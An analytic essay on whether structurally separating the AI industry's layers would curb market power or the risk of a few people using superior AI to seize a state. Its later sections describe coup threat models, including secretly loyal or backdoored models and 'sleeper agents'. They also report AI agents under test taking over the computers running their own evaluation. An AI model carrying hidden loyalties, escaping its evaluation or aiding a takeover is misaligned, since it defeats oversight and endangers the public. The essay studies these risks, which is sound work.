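# Does separating the AI stack address market power or decisive strategic capability?

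## What separating the AI stack means and which harms its advocates name

The AI stack is the chain of industries behind artificial intelligence products. Some companies design and make specialized chips, and others install those chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train AI models, and many more businesses build applications, such as chatbots, on top of the models. A few very large firms now operate in several of these layers. Structural separation is a rule that bars a company in one layer from owning a business in another. American lawmakers have imposed such rules on railroads and banks, and since 2024 two law professors, a policy researcher and a member of Congress have proposed them for AI.

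Advocates of separating the AI stack usually start from "concentration of power", a phrase that covers two different dangers. One is market power, a firm's ability to profit by keeping prices above the competitive level or excluding rivals. The other is decisive strategic capability, which a handful of people would have if they controlled an AI system so far ahead of every other that nobody, including governments, could stop them from using it as they liked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term for much the same position is "decisive strategic advantage". A rule about who may own a data center would not obviously help with both, and judging whether it would requires knowing what the proposed rules would forbid and what they are meant to achieve.

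### Who occupies the four layers

The division of the AI stack into chips, cloud computing, models and applications follows Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), who believe *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* gave the first account of the stack in legal scholarship. At the bottom of the stack, Nvidia designs most of the chips. Estimates collected by Narechania and Sitaraman gave it between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics processors used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and the smallest and most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, at up to $200 million each.

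Three companies dominate the cloud layer. Amazon Web Services had 31 percent of worldwide cloud revenue at the end of 2024, Microsoft's Azure 24 percent and Google's cloud 11 percent, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group. The model layer includes the training data, the models and the means of reaching them. Some models stay on their owners' servers and receive requests from outside software through an API, while others are available for anyone to download. The application layer is by far the most crowded. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, a question to ChatGPT went through an OpenAI application to an OpenAI model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC.

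Vertical integration is one company's ownership of two or more successive layers. Google is fully integrated, with its own AI chips, cloud, models and applications. Microsoft achieved much of the same integration by investing. By 2025 it had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI for a claim on 49 percent of that company's future profits, up to a cap. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Google's parent Alphabet had put in at least $2 billion for a 14 percent stake. Ramzanali draws here on an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, which found that the partnerships shared features of acquisitions, including exclusivity rights and commitments to spend money with the investor. The investors' clouds tended to offer the models of the companies they had invested in. In August 2025, Microsoft's Azure was the only one of the three clouds with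 OpenAI's GPT-5 on its built-in menu of models, while Anthropic's Claude models were on Amazon's and Google's. Although such contracts change often, they matter for the design of a separation rule because a rule that covered only outright ownership would miss them.

Firms that began in other layers of the stack also integrate. Nvidia sells cloud services and has invested in Coreweave, a smaller cloud provider that specializes in AI. OpenAI, a model developer, invested with Oracle in Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI's exclusive use.

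### How separation differs from other remedies

The usual alternative to separation is a conduct rule, which leaves the company whole and regulates how it behaves. For example, a cloud provider might have to offer every customer the same terms, or let customers move their data to a competitor without penalty. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) proposes an "Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act" for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf with some autonomy). Judging by its name, the act would impose conduct rules.

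Ramzanali describes an incident from the FTC inquiry in which a large cloud provider gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a big AI partner. Under a duty not to discriminate, the startup would have to notice and complain, and a regulator would have to establish that favoritism caused the shortage, rather than an earlier order or some technical constraint. Under separation, the provider would own no part of the partner and would have less reason to favor it, but it might still serve its largest customer first. That is a good reason to require neutrality as well as separation, as Ramzanali proposes.

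Separation also differs from a breakup within a single layer. Splitting Amazon's cloud into two competing clouds would add a competitor, while forcing Amazon to sell its cloud would only transfer the same 31 percent of the market to the buyer. Advocates argue that separation would help less directly, because more firms would risk entering the layers above the cloud once the cloud provider no longer competed with the firms that depend on it.

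A drafter then has to decide which layers of the stack to separate and what ties between them to allow. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a strict version for the chip industry, in which chip producers do not "own, operate, or hold investments in" the layers above them. A looser rule might permit minority stakes or long exclusive contracts, which would leave most of the arrangements between the cloud companies and OpenAI or Anthropic untouched.

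Lawmakers have drawn such lines before. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from hauling most goods they produced, so that a railroad with a coal mine could not deny freight cars to other mines. Saxena (2026) recalls in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Congress separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929. It repealed the core of that law, the Glass-Steagall Act, in 1999. Narechania and Sitaraman say internet services grew so quickly partly because a mixture of separation and nondiscrimination rules divided the companies that carried internet traffic from those that ran services over it. The most recent attempt aimed at technology firms, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. Representative Pramila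 Jayapal introduced the bill, which passed the House Judiciary Committee but never became law.

### What each proposal would forbid

Narechania and Sitaraman would use separation alongside interoperability mandates, duties not to discriminate, price regulation, publicly owned computing and cooperatives. They want most of this in place before abuses occur, because antitrust suits come years afterward and deal with one company at a time. They do not want to separate everything. For chips and cloud, they compare three market structures: a monopoly chip supplier, which is roughly what Nvidia has been; several chip makers that each belong to a cloud company; and several independent chip makers that own no businesses higher in the stack. They conclude that the third is best for competition.

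Narechania and Sitaraman then give reasons to doubt that chips should be separated from cloud. Chips designed for a narrow task can run a trained model very efficiently, which favors designing chip and model together. Nvidia also operates supercomputers partly because good engineers want to work on them. They recall the early fights over cable broadband, when cable companies insisted that good service required control of the wires and their opponents wanted competing internet providers to have access. It was hard then, as it is now, to tell a firm's technical arguments for integration from its commercial interest. They conclude that a regulator could sensibly decline to separate chips from cloud for the time being and rely on conduct rules instead. Their caution also seems right because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are designing chips to depend less on Nvidia, and a strict rule would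 take those projects away from the companies with the strongest motive and the most money to challenge Nvidia.

Ramzanali focuses on the cloud. Structural separation is the first of six measures he recommends to Congress. The others are neutrality, data portability and interoperability, designating cloud computing as critical infrastructure, limits on ownership by foreign adversaries, and a requirement that providers verify their customers' identities. Separation is meant to address his complaint that the three big providers' parent companies are at once suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the firms that use their clouds. His blueprint includes annotated sample legislation, so a committee could take it up more readily than a law review article.

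Jayapal's proposal is the most sweeping. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026), released on October 1, outlines a National AI Charter Act. The act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, much as a national bank does, and a company that broke the terms could lose the right to operate. Jayapal had announced the proposal in September at a hearing on surveillance and AI, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. Amba Kak testified there as co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organization whose work on the concentration of computing power Ramzanali also cites.

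Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the fullest account of those terms. Under the proposed framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also ban interlocking boards (the same people directing two companies), cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals, so it would cover partnerships that a simple ownership rule would miss. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, smaller ones would need approval from a new federal authority, and all would have to renew every ten years.

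Saxena reports that when an interviewer asked Jayapal on December 1 whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would. Amazon, which has its headquarters in her district, hosts other developers' models on its cloud and also develops its own family of models, Nova. By the same logic, Google would have to divest either its cloud or its models, and Microsoft probably could not keep both Azure and a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI might also have to give up its interest in Stargate, because the rule also applies to model developers that acquire data centers. The rule might well not affect a chip designer with a cloud business, since Jayapal's proposal treats both as infrastructure. Narechania and Sitaraman would also leave that combination alone for now.

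Broadband Breakfast noted on November 28 that the Charter Act was still a framework and not yet a bill. The framework leaves open which businesses would count as AI companies and what the ownership limits would mean for firms organized in different ways. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, which improves the odds of a hearing, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of any AI legislation as still unclear. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

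### The harms their authors name

The table sorts the harms each author gives as a reason to act. Jayapal's column is based on *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), a Capitol Forum article under her name.

| Harm | Narechania and Sitaraman | Ramzanali | Jayapal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Monopoly prices for chips, high cloud margins, costlier access to models | Cloud profits above a competitive level, opaque discounts | Higher costs for consumers through surveillance |
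| Exclusion of rivals | Self-preferencing, copying of customers' products, lock-in | Conflicts of interest, bundling, high switching costs | Big Tech's "grip on AI" |
| Lost innovation | Investors avoid markets that a dominant platform may enter | Fewer cloud rivals, vulnerable startups | Only by implication: alternative models cannot emerge |
| Fragile supply | Dependence on very few chip makers and clouds | Outages that ground flights and halt government services | Not named |
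| Private political power | Lobbying, the influence of wealth, control over information | Not among his listed harms | Control of AI by a handful of billionaires |
| Seizure of power | Not among their listed harms | Not among his listed harms | Not named |

Narechania and Sitaraman, who also count economic inequality among the harms, come closest to the last row when they discuss democracy. They describe large companies that lobby on taxes and labor law, rich individuals whose preferences prevail over the majority's, and a few model providers with outsized influence over what people read. Each of these corrupts a government that stays in office and keeps holding elections. Using AI to replace the government would be a different harm, and a group would not need lobbyists or a large market share to do it.

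Jayapal does worry about catastrophe. At her September hearing she cited researchers and chief executives who fear that AI could lead to human extinction, and the charter would outlaw models that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. A drafter could stretch the ban on facilitating crime to cover a coup, but she doesn't mention coups. Her framework deals with dangerous models mainly through federal testing before release and a shutdown mechanism that government inspectors could trigger, while separation is meant to break up Big Tech's dominance.

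She would resist that division of labor. She writes that AI risks are "connected and driven by underlying market structures", and on this view a company under less commercial pressure to dominate would also build safer systems. Narechania and Sitaraman argue more cautiously that competition may push developers toward less biased or more private products. Their examples are a cancer diagnostic that stops improving because it has no competitors and a biased face-recognition program that police departments buy because nothing else is on the market. In both cases, customers are stuck with a bad product and would switch to a better one. Someone who wanted to use an AI system to take over a state would have no customers to lose and would want the system to work as well as possible.

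## Market power: higher prices, foreclosure and lost innovation

Companies have market power when their customers have few good alternatives. Economists often measure it with the Lerner index, which is the price minus the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), divided by the price. If a cloud company rents out a chip for $2.00 an hour and an extra hour costs it $1.60, the index is 0.2. If the company had many equal competitors, they would undercut one another until the price reached $1.60 and the index fell to zero. Even a monopolist can't raise its price forever, because each increase drives some buyers away. If it would lose 5 percent of its sales by raising its price 1 percent, it earns the most when the index is 0.2.

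The index is harder to interpret in AI because developers spend so much before the first sale. A developer that charged only the marginal cost of answering a question would never recover the cost of training its model, so a price above marginal cost does not prove harm. It is more worrying if the price stays well above the level that covers all the company's costs, including training, and no competitor undercuts it.

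### Drawing the boundaries of a market

A company can have a great deal of market power in one product market and none in another, so a claim that it has market power is incomplete unless it names the market. Microsoft may have considerable power over offices that depend on its software, but its Copilot chatbot had only 9.4 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2025, against about 75 percent for ChatGPT. Barnett (2026), a law professor who opposes early antitrust action in AI, cites these figures in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*.

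Competition authorities draw a market's boundary by imagining a single seller of every product in a proposed market and asking whether it could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount, usually 5 percent. If so many buyers would switch to other products that the increase would be unprofitable, the authorities add those products to the market.

For AI models, the result depends on whether older and cheaper models count as substitutes for the best ones. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that they largely do. It counts only three or four companies at the front, but many others offer models, often free to download, that would have been the best in the world six months earlier. A company that wants its emails summarized could easily switch to one of these, but one that needs the hardest programming work done might pay the extra 5 percent. For such customers,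 the market may well contain only the leaders.

After defining a market, authorities usually measure its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. Four companies with 25 percent each give an HHI of 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Since 2023 the Justice Department and the FTC have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from 2,500 under the 2010 guidelines. They presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger between companies with shares of 10 and 6 percent would raise it by 120.

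### How concentrated each layer is

The most convenient comparison of the layers comes from the economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who calculated or collected an HHI for each step in AI production as of July 2026. The last column of the table divides 10,000 by the HHI to give the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI.

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
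|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Packaging joins the memory to the processor, and EUV machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI chips but reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of them. That share alone would add almost 7,400 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

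Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the layers where concentration is lowest. His figure for the model layer is weak support for that conclusion. It is a proxy calculated from usage on OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its users presumably like to switch between models, and the data exclude people using the ChatGPT app. Squaring and adding the American chatbot shares that Barnett cites gives a concentration index of about 5,800. The two figures cover different products and dates, and neither measures the concentration of the whole model layer, but a lawyer could reach opposite conclusions by choosing one or the other.

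The cloud figure is more reliable. The shares that Ramzanali reported for the end of 2024 give about 1,660 before counting the smaller providers, which is higher than Akimitsu's figure but still below 1,800. Both figures cover all cloud services worldwide, but a developer that needs thousands of advanced AI chips at once may have fewer suppliers to choose from.

Concentration is also an imperfect guide to market power. Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that an efficient company can win a large share by serving customers better, and that a market with few companies can still have fierce price competition. Akimitsu replies that some steps, such as EUV lithography, have few or no substitutes, so a high concentration index there indicates a bottleneck, which seems right for ASML.

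The HHI is least useful for judging separation, because moving a business to an owner from another layer changes no market share and so leaves the index unchanged, as with the sale of Amazon's cloud. The highest figures in the table belong to ASML and TSMC, which a separation rule would hardly affect because they own no big clouds or model developers. The case for separating the AI stack therefore has to rest on what a company can do to its rivals because it owns more than one layer.

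### Higher prices, and how integration can lower them

A chip maker with market power charges higher prices to the cloud companies and developers that buy its chips. They pass part of the increase on to application companies, which pass part of it on to users. Customers who stop buying because of the higher prices also lose, but the monopolist gains nothing from their loss.

How much a rise in an input's price affects final prices depends on the input's share of costs. If computing makes up half of a developer's costs, a 10 percent rise in its price raises those costs by 5 percent. Akimitsu contrasts this with gallium, a metal used in chips, of which China produces about 99 percent. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely matter. The danger with such inputs is a supply cutoff, which could stop production.

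Model prices have fallen quickly. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), with the more capable GPT-5, which cost $1.25 in August 2025. They treat this as evidence of strong competition, and it is some evidence, but costs have fallen too. If, hypothetically, the marginal cost had dropped from $5.00 to $0.50 over the same period, the Lerner index would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6 while customers paid an eighth of the old price. Customers would be much better off than before but still worse off than under full competition.

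Vertical integration can lower prices by removing a double mark-up, as the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950. In a simple example, one cloud company and one AI developer are each the only seller in their layer. An hour of computing costs the cloud company $20, and the developer has no other costs. At a price of $100 nobody buys, and each dollar off the price brings in one more customer. A single owner of both would earn the most by charging $60, which brings in 40 customers and a profit of $1,600.

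If the two companies are separate, the cloud company earns most by charging the developer $60. The developer adds its own mark-up and charges customers $80. Only 20 customers buy, and the two companies earn $1,200 between them. Customers pay a third more than the integrated monopolist would have charged, and the owners earn less as well.

The result depends on both companies having market power. If ten developers competed to sell the same service, their mark-up would be close to zero, and customers would pay about $60 whether or not the cloud company owned one of the developers. So the fiercer the competition among developers, the weaker this argument for letting a cloud company own one. The companies might also avoid the problem by contract, for instance by having the cloud company sell computing at cost in return for a fixed fee. The argument is stronger lower in the stack, where Nvidia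 supplies most AI chips and three cloud companies rent them out. A cloud company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's mark-up, which is another reason for Narechania and Sitaraman's hesitation about separating chips from cloud computing.

### When foreclosure pays

A company forecloses a rival when it denies the rival an input or a route to customers, or worsens the terms. Competition authorities ask whether the company has both the ability and the incentive to foreclose. Ability depends mainly on the rival's alternatives. If a developer can move to another cloud quickly and at a similar price, the first cloud provider can't harm it much. Incentive depends on whether foreclosure is profitable, since a company that turns away a customer loses that customer's revenue.

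In an invented example, a cloud owner also has its own AI developer. A rival developer buys 100 units of computing from the cloud, and the owner earns a margin of 20 on each, so refusing to sell to the rival would cost the owner 2,000. If all the rival's customers switched to the owner's developer, they would bring in 3,000 in margin. Refusing is therefore profitable only if more than two thirds of them switch. That is a large share in a market with several good developers, because some customers would choose a third developer and others would follow the rival to its new cloud.

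The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Version of the example | Cost to the owner | Gain if all customers move | Share that must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 2,000 | 3,000 | More than 67% |
| Refusal, but the owner resells 90 of the 100 units at the same margin | 200 | 3,000 | More than 7% |
| The owner raises its margin from 20 to 22, and the rival buys 90 units | 20 | 3,000 | About 1% |
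| Outright refusal, but the owner has a claim on only 49% of its developer's profits | 2,000 | 1,470 | Refusal cannot pay |
| Outright refusal, after separation | 2,000 | 0 | Refusal cannot pay |

When computing capacity is scarce, a cloud owner loses little by turning a rival away, because it can rent the same machines to somebody else. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the competition-law scholars Stucke and Ezrachi describe such a shortage in 2024, when demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply and developers waited months for time on cloud servers. Offering the rival slightly worse terms costs the owner even less than refusing, and regulators would find it harder to detect. These incentives may explain how the startup in Ramzanali's incident was treated.

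Separation, in the last row, leaves the cloud owner just as able to hurt a developer but removes the profit from doing so. Minority stakes fall between full ownership and separation. A claim on 49 percent of profits, which Microsoft had in OpenAI before OpenAI restructured, rules out total refusal in this example, but with scarce chips the owner would still come out ahead if about 14 percent of the rival's customers moved.

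Barnett revives an older objection, the single monopoly profit theory. If the cloud owner were the rival's only source of computing, it could take most of the rival's profit by raising its price, without owning a developer itself. It might even lose money by driving the rival out. On this theory, a monopolist that moves into the next layer probably does so for some efficient reason, such as avoiding the double mark-up.

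Barnett accepts that the theory fails in some circumstances, citing Microsoft's conduct toward Netscape in the 1990s. Netscape's browser might eventually have weakened the hold of Windows on personal computers. Microsoft bundled its own browser with Windows at no extra charge and used contracts to keep Netscape out of the main distribution channels. AOL later bought Netscape, and the browser eventually disappeared. Microsoft was protecting its existing monopoly, which was worth far more than any profit from browsers. A comparable case in AI would be a company that weakened a chatbot developer because chatbots were taking users from its search engine. In the arithmetic above, the 3,000 would then grow by the value of the search business being protected.

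Google is the obvious company to suspect of foreclosure, since it has a cloud, models and the leading search engine. Yet in June 2025 OpenAI signed a deal to buy computing from Google's cloud, according to Barnett. A company intent on foreclosure would be unlikely to serve its most successful rival. But this is one contract with a very large customer, on terms that outsiders cannot see, so it is weaker evidence of how Google would treat a small developer.

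### What FTC staff found

The best official evidence on these ties comes from the FTC. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and in January 2025 its staff published their findings. They found that, besides the exclusivity rights and spending commitments that Ramzanali recounts, the cloud companies had received shares of revenue and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The staff warned that the deals could reduce other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about them that competitors do not have.

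This evidence mainly concerns cloud companies' ability to foreclose rivals. The staff described contracts that would make foreclosure easier, but they did not establish that a cloud company had used its position to drive out a rival, or that prices had risen as a result.

Some of the contracts have since become less restrictive. Barnett recounts that OpenAI began with Microsoft's Azure as its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 the exclusivity became a right of first refusal, which Microsoft gave up in October 2025. By then OpenAI had also agreed to buy $11.9 billion of computing from CoreWeave. Barnett infers that Microsoft could not have kept OpenAI to itself even if it had wanted to. But regulators in several countries were examining the partnership when the terms changed, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the market and how much to the scrutiny.

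The most complete map of these ties is the dataset in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which links about 9,700 organizations using more than 13,000 public documents. Cen and colleagues warn that public documents omit private deals. They describe circular financing, in which money passes between companies that invest in one another and returns to where it started, as a possible sign of concentration and anticompetitive behavior. Similar deals complicate the cloud figures above. When a cloud company invests in a developer that must spend the money on that company's servers, part of the company's market share comes from its own investment.

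### Lost innovation

Foreclosure also hurts people who never deal with the foreclosed company, because it prevents products that would otherwise have existed. This is the hardest harm to measure, since the comparison is with products nobody made.

Stucke and Ezrachi worry more about the direction of innovation than its quantity. A startup can build an application on OpenAI's model and use it to compete with translators or tutors, but OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use the model's output to develop competing models. Google's terms and Meta's license for Llama 2 had similar rules, although anyone could download Llama 2. Stucke and Ezrachi expect something like an app store, full of new products that don't threaten the store's owner. They add that if the model's owner launched its own language-learning app, it could give a competing app slower answers or an older model. Investors who foresaw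 this would be reluctant to fund the competitor.

Goldstein and Salib answer that some market power helps innovation. They rely on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, for the claim that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but not so much that they can't profit from a new idea. Patents work on the same principle. The companies with the best models can charge high prices for a few months until competitors catch up, and then they have to improve again. Even if AI became a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib think the best response might be to do nothing for now.

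The two arguments are about different kinds of market power. A lead that imitators erode within months can reward invention without blocking anyone for long. Control over an input that imitators need, such as cloud capacity, could slow them down, and Aghion and Howitt's argument gives no reason to welcome that delay. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis, and they concede that chips and cloud look considerably more concentrated than models.

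### Whether AI markets are heading for monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two could. Railroads are the classic case, because a second track between the same towns doubles the cost and adds little. Training a model costs far more than answering a question, so one company with all the customers would have the lowest cost per question. Some scholars add that more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Stucke and Ezrachi draw on this argument when they warn that the model layer could tip toward a few winners, as search and social media did.

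Goldstein and Salib reply that the market is large enough, relative to the cost of training, for several companies to each train their own model. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at about $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. They also argue that developers now improve models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers, and that this depends more on well-designed problems than on a large number of users.

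Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers is the most important and also the most disputed. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. Less than two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. Barnett, who is equally skeptical of antitrust intervention, cites an estimate of about $500 million for DeepSeek's total development and infrastructure costs. His defense of the partnerships depends on entry being expensive, because he argues that only a company like Microsoft could have financed OpenAI, while Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on entry being cheap. Both can be right if it is cheap to build models slightly behind the best ones but still expensive to build the best, but then followers hold down prices only for customers who don't need the best model.

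Stucke and Ezrachi rely largely on data from 2021 to 2024, and parts of their account are out of date. They thought Microsoft had the upper hand over OpenAI, and they quote Microsoft's chief executive as saying "We are below them, above them, around them." OpenAI has since found other suppliers. They also describe a competitive market as one where no company operates in more than one layer, which is a stricter standard than economists usually apply. They do say what could prove them wrong, such as cheaper computing, easy switching between models and better open models, and some of these have happened.

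The money for entry still comes largely from companies in neighboring layers. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026 that drew on Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. A strict ban on stakes across layers would have excluded Amazon, and Nvidia too unless the ban covered only cloud companies. Barnett would count this against separation, since independent developers might find it harder to raise money while the largest companies could fall back on their own models. An advocate of separation would see the round as more evidence that infrastructure owners are buying their way into every leading developer. How much separation would hurt independent developers depends on whether other investors would replace the excluded companies, and nobody has yet tested this on rounds of that size.

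On the evidence so far, the market for models is not a monopoly, although the largest company's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. The evidence of market power is strongest for chips and the machines that make them. Foreclosure by cloud companies is plausible but poorly documented.

Goldstein and Salib, who both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, also describe a future in which looking for market power would miss AI companies they call "immensely powerful". In their scenario for 2045, four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of a much larger world economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their prices close to marginal cost, so their Lerner index is near zero, and their profits are about 1 percent of revenue.

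## Decisive strategic capability: how control of the most capable AI could become control of a state

In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, customers of the four companies would be fairly safe from high prices because they could switch to another of the four. But a government's safety depends on being able to make each company obey the law, by force if necessary. Having other suppliers would not protect it from a company that had become stronger than the government's police and army.

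### What makes a lead decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let one project "achieve complete world domination". The holder might be a group of people or the AI system itself. Decisive strategic capability is narrower because it covers only people who hold a lead in AI.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the other side has. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had few of them and the Soviet Union had a very large army in Europe, so the United States still could not dictate to everyone.

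Seizing one country takes less than dominating the world, so a smaller lead in AI might be enough. But the leaders of a coup in the country with the best AI might go on to control the rest of the world, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought on how a few people could use AI to take over a government.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the outcome that worries people about such a lead. They define extreme power concentration as a scenario in which AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", in a way that entrenches itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. Their definition has three components:

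- **Acquiring power.** Someone gains power because of AI. One developer or country might have much better models than the rest, or control most of the chips. An aggressor might also get more out of the same AI than a defender does.
- **Disempowering a majority.** The holder uses that power against most people, for example through a coup, mass surveillance, control over what people read, or the replacement of their labor.
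- **Entrenchment.** The new order becomes permanent. Rulers have always needed generals, officials and workers, and sooner or later they have died. AI could do the work of all those people, and the values built into it could outlast the ruler.

A capability lead is therefore one way to meet the first component, but it does not by itself meet the other two. A company that got far ahead, sold its models at a fair price and lost its lead two years later would not have produced extreme power concentration.

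Stead and Hobbs take their idea of power from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the likelihood of getting one's way despite resistance. Market power is weaker in this respect. A monopolist can overcharge, but it still depends on customers choosing to pay, courts enforcing its contracts and police protecting its property. Someone with decisive strategic capability could get their way without the consent of customers or the help of courts and police.

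### Why a coup needs supporters, and how AI could replace them

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have almost none, largely because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup has to persuade enough people to join and keep the rest from finding out. Large secret projects have had the same difficulty. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*.

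Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. No current system does so in all these fields. The report identifies three ways such AI could remove the need for supporters.

The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly puts one leader's instructions above everything else. Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders. A head of state could get such robots without revealing any bad intention, because he is often the commander in chief and can say that soldiers ought to obey him.

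A secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve the institution that bought it but actually works for someone else, is harder to guard against. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is the head of a leading AI developer. After replacing most of his engineers with AI, he could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. Some of those models might eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they receive a particular signal. But Forethought wrote in 2025 that it would still be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work required many people.

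Exclusive access means that a few people can use far more capable AI than everyone else. Conspirators with this access could ask the AI to design weapons, break into other people's systems or plan a political campaign, and their opponents would have nothing comparable. They would not need an army that has already replaced its soldiers with robots.

Only exclusive access requires a capability lead. A president could give singularly loyal AI to the police even if ten companies sold equally good models. A lead does make secret loyalties harder to find, since auditors would have weaker tools than the developer used to build the model. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* goes further and treats the automation of labor as the main driver of power concentration, ahead of any decisive lead. Workers have leverage over their rulers because rulers need them, and they would lose it if AI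 could do the work, whoever made the AI. This seems right for domestic repression, but a company trying to overpower a government that has its own AI would still need a lead.

### The argument from a lead, in five steps

The argument that a lead in AI could become control of a state has five premises:

1. AI comes to exceed the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power.
2. One project gets far ahead of the others.
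3. Only a few people can use that project's best systems, or use them without restrictions.
4. The lead outruns the defenses of the state and of rival developers.
5. Those few people use it to take power.

Someone could find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. As an illustration, if each of the five premises had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent. People who broadly accept the argument can therefore think the danger is serious without thinking it is likely.

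### Whether AI will surpass the experts

Forethought's case for the first premise rests on both the quality and the quantity of AI workers. It calculates that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, a single project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Because they would work about five times as many hours as people do, they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. They would also think much faster than people, so one copy might do a month's thinking in a day.

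*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano helped invent one of the standard methods of training chatbots and later headed safety work at the American government's main AI agency. He was talking about AI that escapes human control, so his figure is not an estimate of the risk of a human coup. It is still relevant to the first premise, because AI that could overthrow a government by itself could presumably do it on someone's behalf.

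Hadshar cites a much slower estimate, from a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. The two forecasts are of different things, since seizing power does not require AI that can do every job. A coup might depend mostly on hacking, where progress has been easier to see. The main example in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) is an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

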